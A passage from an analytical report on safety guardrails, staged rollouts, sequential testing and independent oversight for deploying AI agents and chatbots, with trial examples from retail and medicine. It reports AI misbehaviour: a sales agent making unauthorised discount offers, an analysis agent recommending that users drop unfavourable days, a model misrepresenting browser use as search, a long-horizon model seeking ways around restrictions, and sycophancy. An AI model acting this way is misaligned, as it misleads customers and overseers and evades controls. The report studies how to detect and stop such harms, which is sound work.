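The return guardrail has a similar weakness. It covers all orders, so it is not very sensitive to whether the agent talked people into purchases they regretted. Javo raised the share of visitors who bought something by 8%, which means about eight new orders for every 100 that would have happened anyway. If customers returned the usual 4.1% of those 100, they could have returned almost 11% of the new orders before the overall return rate reached its limit of 4.6%.

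Cancellations may have been harder to test, because only travel sites take bookings. If these sites had a quarter of the traffic and 2.2% of their visitors booked (the overall rate assumed in the trial's plan), the standard error would be about 0.33 points, and an agent with no effect on cancellations would pass only about 45% of the time. Javo passed comfortably because its measured cancellation rate was lower than the control group's.

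The trial also checked complaints on each site every week, and could pause an agent if complaints exceeded three times the site's earlier rate. But a guardrail that works well for the whole trial can be almost useless on a single site, where there are few complaints to count. An average site sent Javo about 2,600 visitors a week, who would normally make about one complaint every two weeks. Even if that rate tripled, the trial would need five or six weeks of data to have an 80% chance of confirming the increase.

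### The pause on two sites

The weekly rule for unauthorised offers was much more sensitive. It paused an agent on a site if more than 0.1% of conversations contained such an offer. Each AI agent had about 210 conversations a week on an average site, so a single offer was enough to pause it there.

This rule paused a live agent on two sites, for a total of five site-days out of 15,300. The paper doesn't say which agent was paused, but it was presumably the GPT-5.2 agent, since the paper counts three unauthorised offers by that agent and none by Javo. The offers got past a filter that was supposed to check every discount against the site's own data, so it is worth measuring what an agent tells customers even when a filter is in place.

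### What happened without the constraint training

AISO Boost trained Javo on 34,000 examples of constraints, such as not inventing discounts, not making claims that the catalogue doesn't support, and passing the customer to a person on request. It also built a version without these examples and compared the two offline:

| Version | Sales score (0 to 10) | Retail tasks completed within policy |
|---|---|---|
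| Original model, before any sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Javo without the constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |

The sales score comes from SalesLLM, a benchmark in which the agent sells to a simulated customer. The policy score comes from τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can complete customers' requests while following a shop's rules.

Without the constraint examples, the model sold slightly better but followed the rules less reliably than before it had any sales training. The 0.12 gain in sales score could be noise (the confidence interval for Javo runs from 6.87 to 7.15), but this version also scored higher with a second simulated customer and on a second sales benchmark. A company that looked only at sales would therefore probably have picked it.

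This version would have failed an offline guardrail, because its policy score was seven points below the original model's and the plan allowed a drop of at most three. AISO Boost didn't try it on real customers, so we don't know how many more false promises it would have made or whether the shared filter would have caught them.

### How much weight the sales trial can bear

Benjamin Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, founded and runs AISO Boost. He discloses this and does not claim study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval. Many of the sites came through his network of clients and agencies.

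The comparison with human staff shows why registration matters. Under the plan, Javo would count as non-inferior if the data ruled out a conversion rate more than 10% below that of human staff, but the results use a margin of 7%. The measured difference was +0.5%, with a confidence interval from −5.0% to +6.0%, so Javo meets both margins. But readers can't check which margin came first or when the company set the guardrail margins. An appendix lists deviations from "the registered plan", although the paper doesn't otherwise describe the plan as registered.

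Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Javo's revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no agent. The paper doesn't mention this. Among visitors who chatted, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's. Under the plan's assumptions, those visitors account for about 29% of all conversions, so the difference should raise total conversions by about 6%. Revenue per visitor could be 16.9% higher only if Javo's customers also spent much more per order.

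The data may be correct, but until someone independent checks them, the trial is more useful as an example of how to set guardrails than as evidence that sales agents are harmless.

### How large a harm could other trials rule out?

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had return rates and customer ratings for four of the AI uses: product descriptions, marketing messages, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, and better translation of searches. They set no margins, but looked for signs of deterioration and found none. Returns fell significantly for product descriptions (by 3.9%) and marketing messages (by 11.4%).

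The chatbot is the closest comparison to Javo, and it has the least precise result. It raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic message that no help was available. Only 3,076 of the 44,614 participants bought anything. The return rate was 2.1% higher in relative terms with the chatbot, with a standard error of 5.8%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%, and the chatbot would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10%. Fang and colleagues also note that returns may understate dissatisfaction when returning a product is a lot of trouble. Two of the five authors consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

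Medical trials set a higher standard in some respects. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read it. The AI saves radiologists' time but could miss cancers, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, made interval cancers the primary outcome. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The margin for an acceptable rise in interval cancers was 20% in relative terms. The trial was registered, and public bodies and cancer charities paid for it.

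The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper bound above the limit of 1.20. If the true rates had been equal, a trial with this many cancers would have had only about a one-in-five chance of passing. The trial included more than 100,000 women, which was barely enough to rule out a 20% rise in a harm with a base rate of 0.18%.

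The researchers also checked safety before they had the count of interval cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with 1.5% false positives in both groups. This analysis couldn't replace the interval cancer count, but it could have revealed a serious drop in detection years earlier. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered one country and one screening round, so it provides little evidence about how radiologists perform after years of relying on the AI.

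*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of a tool built on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible mistakes. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the adjusted odds ratio favoured the AI, at 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics; one clinic supplied 585 control patients and only 90 AI patients. A guardrail that compared the raw averages would have favoured the control group, though neither comparison shows a clear effect.

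The team had sized the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but it was much too small to detect differences in rare harms. Of the patients analysed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in these events would take more than 100,000 patients. The team calls the assistance "safe" in the abstract, but warns in the discussion against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety, partly because the trial had no non-inferiority margin for harm.

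The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals make these results easier to compare:

| Trial | Harm | Margin set in advance | Largest relative rise compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selling in the Wild* | Complaints | 25% | About 0% (rough estimate) |
| Fang and colleagues, chatbot | Returns | None | 13% |
| Gommers and colleagues | Interval cancers | 20% | 18% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure | None | 8% (in the odds) |
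| Agweyu and colleagues | Death or hospital admission | None | 94% (in the odds) |

The estimate for the most serious harm in the table is the most uncertain. The complaint result is precise because the trial had millions of visitors, but a complaint to a web shop is a minor harm.

Severe outcomes are sometimes common enough to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which AI read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Because so many of these patients were seriously ill, the trial would also have had a fair chance of detecting an equally large increase in deaths.

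When severe outcomes are rare, researchers can measure the mistakes that might lead to them. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent warnings and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which the AI gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, and follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A trial comparing two versions of the AI would need about 4,000 patients per group to detect a 20% rise in harmful recommendations from that 7.8% rate. To detect a 20% rise in deaths and hospital admissions from the rate in the Kenyan trial's control group, it would need about 93,000 per group. The drawback of measuring mistakes is that nobody knows how often a harmful recommendation leads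 to patient harm.

### Has a safety outcome stopped a deployment?

Apart from the five site-days in the sales trial, none of these trials stopped or paused a system because of harm. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, but it ran to its planned end.

The nearest case involves a simpler technology, the automatic alerts that many hospitals use to warn doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. These alerts follow a fixed rule and don't use machine learning. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that early studies without randomisation mostly found benefits. But in a randomised trial from 2021, death rates in non-teaching hospitals were higher with the alerts than with usual care, and an earlier trial found more dialysis among patients on surgical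 wards. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between the alerts and lower mortality.

The harm appeared in subgroups, so some of it may be due to chance. But AI tools that also interrupt doctors with advice could carry the same risk. A correct warning can still do harm if it prompts unnecessary treatment, and a hospital that had relied on the early studies would have had no reason to look for this harm.

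Organisations also withdraw AI tools without a trial. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* reports that Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that advised patients where to seek care. Nine times out of ten, it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had better options. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, so low demand probably contributed to the decision. Such a common error can be detected without an experiment, but randomised guardrails are needed for harms that are otherwise hard to distinguish from problems people already have.

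### Do teams publish the guardrails that failed?

Guardrails seem to fail fairly often inside companies, judging by Spotify's 42% rollback rate, although Spotify defines rollbacks broadly. Published AI trials look much better. This may be because companies drop harmful versions in earlier tests, so only the safer ones reach a large trial. But companies also have little reason to publish trials in which their products harmed customers.

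Published trials can overstate how often guardrails hold if teams are more likely to publish good results. Suppose guardrails fail in 20 of 100 trials, and teams publish 40% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Readers would see 32 successes and two failures, and would conclude that guardrails hold 94% of the time instead of 80%.

Many trial results go undisclosed even in medicine, where researchers are supposed to register trials. In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) looked for the results of 74 registered randomised trials of health AI that had finished before 2021. Only 27 (36.5%) had disclosed results within three years. The search relied on registration numbers, so it may have missed some papers, and the researchers didn't test whether bad results were more likely to go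 undisclosed. They could count the missing trials because the registry listed them, but companies' A/B tests have no public registry, so outsiders can't tell how many there were.

Published trials can also leave out harm data. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only two of 11 studies had a pre-set plan for monitoring adverse events. Another review, *Examining the role of AI technology in online mental healthcare*, rated eight studies at high risk of selective reporting. These studies tended to report only user satisfaction and continued use, although their plans also included psychiatric measures. This omission is especially serious for a chatbot, because a flattering one can do well on both satisfaction and continued use. Most of the studies in that review were also by the tools' developers.

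AI can make it easier to find a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose employees analyse experiments with an AI agent. Some asked it whether their result was significant in any seven-day period. In a number of sessions, the agent itself recommended such tricks, for example leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Picking out a shorter period could also make a failed guardrail look harmless, since a test for deterioration is less likely to detect harm with less data. The company now audits these sessions and advises teams to base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment.

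## How should a pilot lead to full deployment?

When a pilot passes its guardrails, most companies continue with a staged rollout. They release the new version to a growing share of users and decide at each stage whether to continue, pause or reverse.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes Uber's system. In its example, a feature goes to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%, with one day at each stage. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version. Software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes and completed orders, and alerts the developers if a measure gets significantly worse. Someone can then switch the feature off.

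A new AI model should go through two more stages before any customer sees it. One sensible division of the work looks like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who decides | What triggers a pause or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored data | Frequent faults and large changes in known kinds of bad reply | Model developers and safety staff | A score beyond a limit set in advance |
| Internal use | Faults that appear only in real work | Safety staff | One serious incident |
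| About 1% of users | Severe failures and, on a very large service, small rises in rare harms | Software, with a safety reviewer on call | Any guardrail that significantly worsens |
| Up to 50% of users | Small average effects | Launch reviewers | A guardrail that fails its non-inferiority test |
| Full release | Overload, and problems among users the pilot left out | Operations and safety staff | Incidents or complaints above their usual level |
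| Holdout | Slow harms | Someone accountable for users' welfare | A gap that the company agreed in advance not to accept |

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) argue in *SQR* that the early stages of a rollout serve to limit damage, and that a team should measure the effect at 50%, for at least a week. If a share q of users gets the new version and the rest are the control group, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about five times as large at 5% as at 50%. People often treat the stages as if they all had the same purpose. At LinkedIn, an experiment went through four stages on average and spent about six days at each, whether 5% or 50% of users had the new version.

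Keeping a rollout small for longer isn't always safer. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change reduces revenue by 1%. A 50% rollout can detect this in two days, losing 1.0% of a day's revenue, while a 10% rollout loses 1.4% over two weeks and still can't detect it. The number of people harmed can be calculated the same way.

### What replaying old conversations can predict

Finding faults takes the least effort on stored or simulated data. The bank Nubank runs its AI customer-service agents through simulated conversations, and a batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), this caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But the simulation uses stand-ins for any tools that make changes, such as to an account, so it can't test what happens in the bank's real systems.

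OpenAI estimates how often a new model will misbehave with a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. A language model then grades the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for unfamiliar ones. After release, OpenAI grades real traffic the same way to check its predictions.

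OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 means predicting 15 or 6.7. Some predictions were far worse. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports that the largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

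The method was better at predicting the direction of change. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the categories that both covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

These figures cover only behaviours that turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before a release which ones will. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the old model's rates would continue. OpenAI fixed its predictions before looking at the real rates, but it made them with a method it had improved after the release.

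With errors of this size, a simulation can't replace a pilot. If the true rate of a harm rises from 0.15% to 0.165%, a typical prediction of the new rate could be 0.11% or 0.25%, so the simulation couldn't reliably detect the rise. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. A company could cancel some of this error by replaying the old model through the same system and comparing its simulated rate with the new model's.

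Sampling more conversations would help detect rare behaviours, but could still miss the rarest ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Replay also can't show how people respond. The candidate writes one reply to a conversation that the old model shaped, and the simulation ends there. A new model could draw a user into a delusion over several weeks, and no single reply might look alarming. OpenAI says simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but those estimates were of misbehaviour in replies, not of harm to users. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of having their data used to improve models.

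Models rarely recognise simulated conversations as tests, which gives them a clear advantage over traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

### A pause during internal use

Internal use can reveal behaviour that stored data doesn't contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access and monitored the model. It sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. Existing tests had not captured this behaviour, and OpenAI paused internal access.

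Before restoring it, the company built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. The company also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those still missed to be minor. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because safeguards designed after an incident should do well on that incident. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. OpenAI alone judged whether the changes were sufficient.

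This account involved no guardrail metric, and none was needed, because anyone who saw such an incident could tell that the model had caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) makes a similar distinction for drugs. A single case of some rare reactions is enough to implicate the drug, but a single heart attack in an elderly patient isn't, so researchers have to compare rates between groups. A company therefore needs one trigger for single incidents, such as an AI agent exceeding its permissions, and another for differences between groups in the rate of events such as mental-health crises among chatbot users.

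### How many people does each stage put at risk?

The company can detect some harms only by comparing the new model with the old one, and it has to expose enough people to the new model to see the difference. Suppose the new model raises the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.165%. On a service with 800 million weekly users, a 1% rollout reaches eight million people, and about 1,200 more of them show these signs each week than would have with the old model. At full release, the weekly increase is about 120,000 people.

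The table gives the chance of detecting this rise within a week, using a one-sided 5% test and a control group of the same size. The imperfect classifier is the one described earlier, which catches 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others.

| Weekly users | Share on the new version | Additional people affected in a week | Detection, perfect classifier | Detection, imperfect classifier |
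|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 0.01% | 12 | 19% | 11% |
| 800 million | 0.1% | 120 | 77% | 38% |
| 800 million | 1% | 1,200 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 million | 1% | 1 or 2 | 8% | 7% |
| 1 million | 50% | 75 | 60% | 28% |

A week at 1% works well for the large service because it reveals the problem while harming about one-hundredth as many people as a week of full release would. Moving to 100% before the result is in would lose this benefit.

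The small product has no such option, because even with half its users on each version, it can't reach the usual 80% power in a week. Running the test longer would help if most affected users were different people each week. If 30% of those who show the signs in one week also show them in any other given week, the product would need about three weeks at 50%, and half its users would be exposed to the harm during that time. A small company has to rely more on tests before release and on more common warning signs, such as poor replies to people in distress.

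A large company can reduce the exposure further by using a bigger control group. If nearly everyone on the old version counts as a control, the test needs about 450,000 people on the new version instead of 864,000. Zhao and colleagues keep the groups equal because users behave differently on different days, so pooling data from stages with different ratios can produce a false difference between the groups. A company can avoid this by analysing each stage separately and then combining the estimates.

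### How to check every day without raising false alarms

A company that wants to stop harm early has to look at the data before the experiment is over. With an ordinary significance test, each look is another chance for a false alarm. If a team checks a two-sided 5% test every day for two weeks, and a similar amount of data arrives each day, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that if the team kept checking forever, a false alarm would be certain.

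Repeated checks are more dangerous when a guardrail has to pass a non-inferiority test. A change that worsens the guardrail by the full margin should pass only 5% of the time, but if the team checks daily and expands the rollout as soon as the guardrail passes, the change has about a 20% chance of passing within two weeks.

Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. One type works like a fair bet against the claim that the change has no effect. The test starts with a stake of 1 and, as data arrive, multiplies it by how many times more likely the new data are under a range of possible effects than under no effect. If the change has no effect, the stake's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A team that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often it checks.

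The same idea gives a confidence interval that is valid at every look simultaneously. Uber uses this version:

difference ± √( V(V + τ)/τ × [2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V)] )

V is the square of the standard error so far, α is the false-alarm rate, and τ reflects how large an effect the company expects. Even with the best τ for that moment, this interval extends at least 3.03 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. The company would need about 2.4 times as many users to make it as narrow as the ordinary one.

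*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations of experiments with no real effect. Checking an ordinary test continuously produced a false positive in about 35% of runs by the time 2,500 people had taken part. The always-valid test's wider interval kept that rate below 5%.

In the 1% rollout above, the benefit easily outweighs this drawback. The difference would be about 7.6 standard errors after a full week. If cases arrive evenly, it would be about four standard errors after two days, which would probably trigger an alarm. The company could then stop after about 340 additional people had shown the signs, instead of 1,200.

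For a smaller test with a known end date, a group sequential test is usually better. The company estimates the final number of users in advance and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the planned looks. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* simulated 500 users per group and 14 looks. The group sequential test detected a real effect 90% to 93% of the time, compared with 67% to 72% for always-valid tests. A single test at the end would have detected it about 94% of the time, so the extra looks reduced detection only slightly. But if the test ran well past its planned size, the false-alarm rate rose to 7% or 8%.

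Johari and colleagues used data from more than 40,000 experiments to compare their always-valid test with ordinary tests planned for exactly the right effect size. The always-valid test sometimes finished sooner, but it could need two to three times as many users. When the planned effect size was off by 30% to 50%, which is common, the always-valid test typically finished much sooner.

Like ordinary tests, sequential tests raise too many false alarms if they count a returning user as a new person each day. Uber and Meta both adjust their standard errors to account for this. Bayesian methods don't automatically prevent the false alarms that come from checking results repeatedly. Spotify warns that the default Bayesian rule on most platforms produces as many false alarms as repeatedly checking an ordinary test.

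Early stopping can also work against guardrails. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) report a group sequential method that cut the average length of about 2,000 Meta experiments from 14 days to eight. The rule considers one metric and can stop a test for either failure or success. The researchers found that staff often wait for guardrails to settle before acting on the result, and propose that an automated agent enforce the rule.

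That makes sense for abandoning a change, but the staff have a point about launching one. If information accumulates evenly, a guardrail with 80% power after 14 days has only about 59% after eight. Perini and colleagues acknowledge that delaying a launch doesn't increase the risk of a false success. A company should let the primary metric end a test early only if the guardrails have also passed.

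### A lower bar for stopping than for launching

Medical researchers face the same problem and usually give the interim results to a data monitoring committee, a group of experts independent of the company or institution that runs the trial. These experts are often the only people who can see the results by treatment group while the trial is running. They look at benefits and harms together and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA strongly recommends such a committee when participants risk death or serious illness.

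These committees generally need less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* highlights this principle in the FDA's draft guidance. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol for a trial of aspirin in kidney patients, also adopts it, but warns that repeated looks at the data can produce a signal of harm that later disappears.

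Not all trials use the lower bar. *When enough is enough* describes a trial of rapid fluid treatment for severely ill children in Africa. The trial's protocol required "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better. Its committee had no fixed stopping rule, and recommended stopping after more children had died with the rapid fluids than without them.

A lower bar for evidence of harm is easier to justify in a staged rollout, because a pause does little harm and can be reversed. Suppose a company accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm for signs of suicidal planning instead of 5%. It then needs about 396,000 users per group to detect the 10% rise, less than half of the original 864,000. The downside is that it will pause one in five harmless changes and spend a few days investigating each.

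This works only for a few serious harms, because false alarms add up across guardrails and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Page load time can keep the stricter 5% level.

### Why a passed pilot can fail at scale

Even a large, well-run pilot tests one version on one group of people for a limited time. The full release may differ in all three respects.

Zhao and colleagues warn about testing in a couple of cities and then releasing everywhere. A chatbot company might do something similar by starting with paying subscribers. Suppose a new model raises the rate of a harm by 0.2 percentage points, but only among people at high risk. If 5% of subscribers are at high risk, the average rise in the pilot is 0.01 points. If 15% of all users are at high risk, the average rise at full release is 0.03 points. With a margin of 0.015 points, the change would pass the pilot, although the rise at full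 release would be twice the margin. Choosing the pilot group at random from all users prevents this mismatch, except for any caused by people who join after the launch.

A fast schedule can also reach full deployment before a slow harm appears. With one day per stage, as in Uber's example, a model reaches everyone by the fifth day, before anyone has used it for a week. Memory of past conversations makes this worse, because a model's effect may grow as it stores more information about the user. OpenAI says that in some cases memory increased the effects of sycophancy.

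After the test, a company may still edit the system prompt, connect a new tool or adjust a filter, often without running another A/B test. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Williams and colleagues point out that changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A company should therefore treat an important prompt change as a new version with its own small rollout.

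Several updates may also be safe separately but harmful together. If a company tests ten changes at once, each on an independent 10% of users, only one person in ten billion would get all ten, so the company learns nothing about the full combination from the separate tests. It therefore needs to test the exact package it will release, including the system prompt, although the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed that this is not sufficient.

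A company also has to be able to reverse the release quickly. If a rollback takes a day, as it did for that update, the company should allow for another day of harm when deciding how fast to expand.

### Who should hold the veto?

In most of these systems, the people who want to launch also run the rollout. At LinkedIn, engineers and product managers usually carried out each step. Uber's software can reverse a feature automatically, and *AgentX* describes a similar automatic block for severe deterioration. Automation helps when speed matters, but people still have to choose the metrics and thresholds, and can usually override them.

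A company could set up its own version of a data monitoring committee, a few people with no stake in the launch who see the guardrail results first and can pause the rollout without the product team's consent. A company that runs thousands of tests a year can't convene a full committee for each one. The FDA recognises this problem in short trials and suggests planned pauses or a single independent monitor. One person on call could cover routine updates, and a committee could review new models and any alarm about serious harm.

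Internal reviewers still work for the company. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues for outside audits in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). He notes that social media companies gave researchers access voluntarily and then withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, and Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. Outsiders can at least see public posts on social media, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

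Companies have a good reason to keep those conversations private. OpenAI says labs usually can't share them with outside researchers, even though they contain the most informative evidence about how models behave. Companies may also worry that outside review would slow releases or reveal unfinished products to competitors.

Privacy doesn't justify keeping everything internal, though. To check a guardrail, an auditor needs the plan, the number of users in each group and how many of them the classifier flagged, none of which identifies anyone. Auditors could test the classifier on conversations from people who agree to share them.

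Outsiders can already make rough checks with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. The simulation with public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Public data is therefore useful for spotting large differences, but much too imprecise to replace access to the A/B test.

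A practical arrangement would give the immediate veto to an independent person inside the company, who can act within hours. An outside auditor would regularly check the thresholds, the alarms and every override, and could review the results for a major new model before its rollout goes beyond 1%.

### What European law requires of real-world tests

The EU's AI Act regulates some tests on real people, but probably not most A/B tests of chatbots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, took effect three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

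The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The detailed rules in Articles 60 and 61 apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider must submit a testing plan to a national authority and get its approval, which can be automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for six more.

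The 2026 amendment extended this kind of testing to more products by adding *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the extended testing rules.

These rules are designed for temporary tests of systems that aren't yet on the market. A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system under the Act, and an update to one changes a product that is already on the market. A company that gives such an update to 1% of its users will therefore rarely need an approved testing plan or specific consent under Article 60, although data-protection law and the Act's separate duties for the most capable models still apply. Belli argues that the AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on advanced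 AI, both depend mainly on self-assessment, in which the company chooses the method and defines the harm.

US drug rules require a data monitoring committee only when researchers test an emergency treatment on patients who can't consent. Users in an A/B test usually haven't consented to the particular experiment either. The risks to them are normally much smaller, but they may not be for a harm such as suicide.
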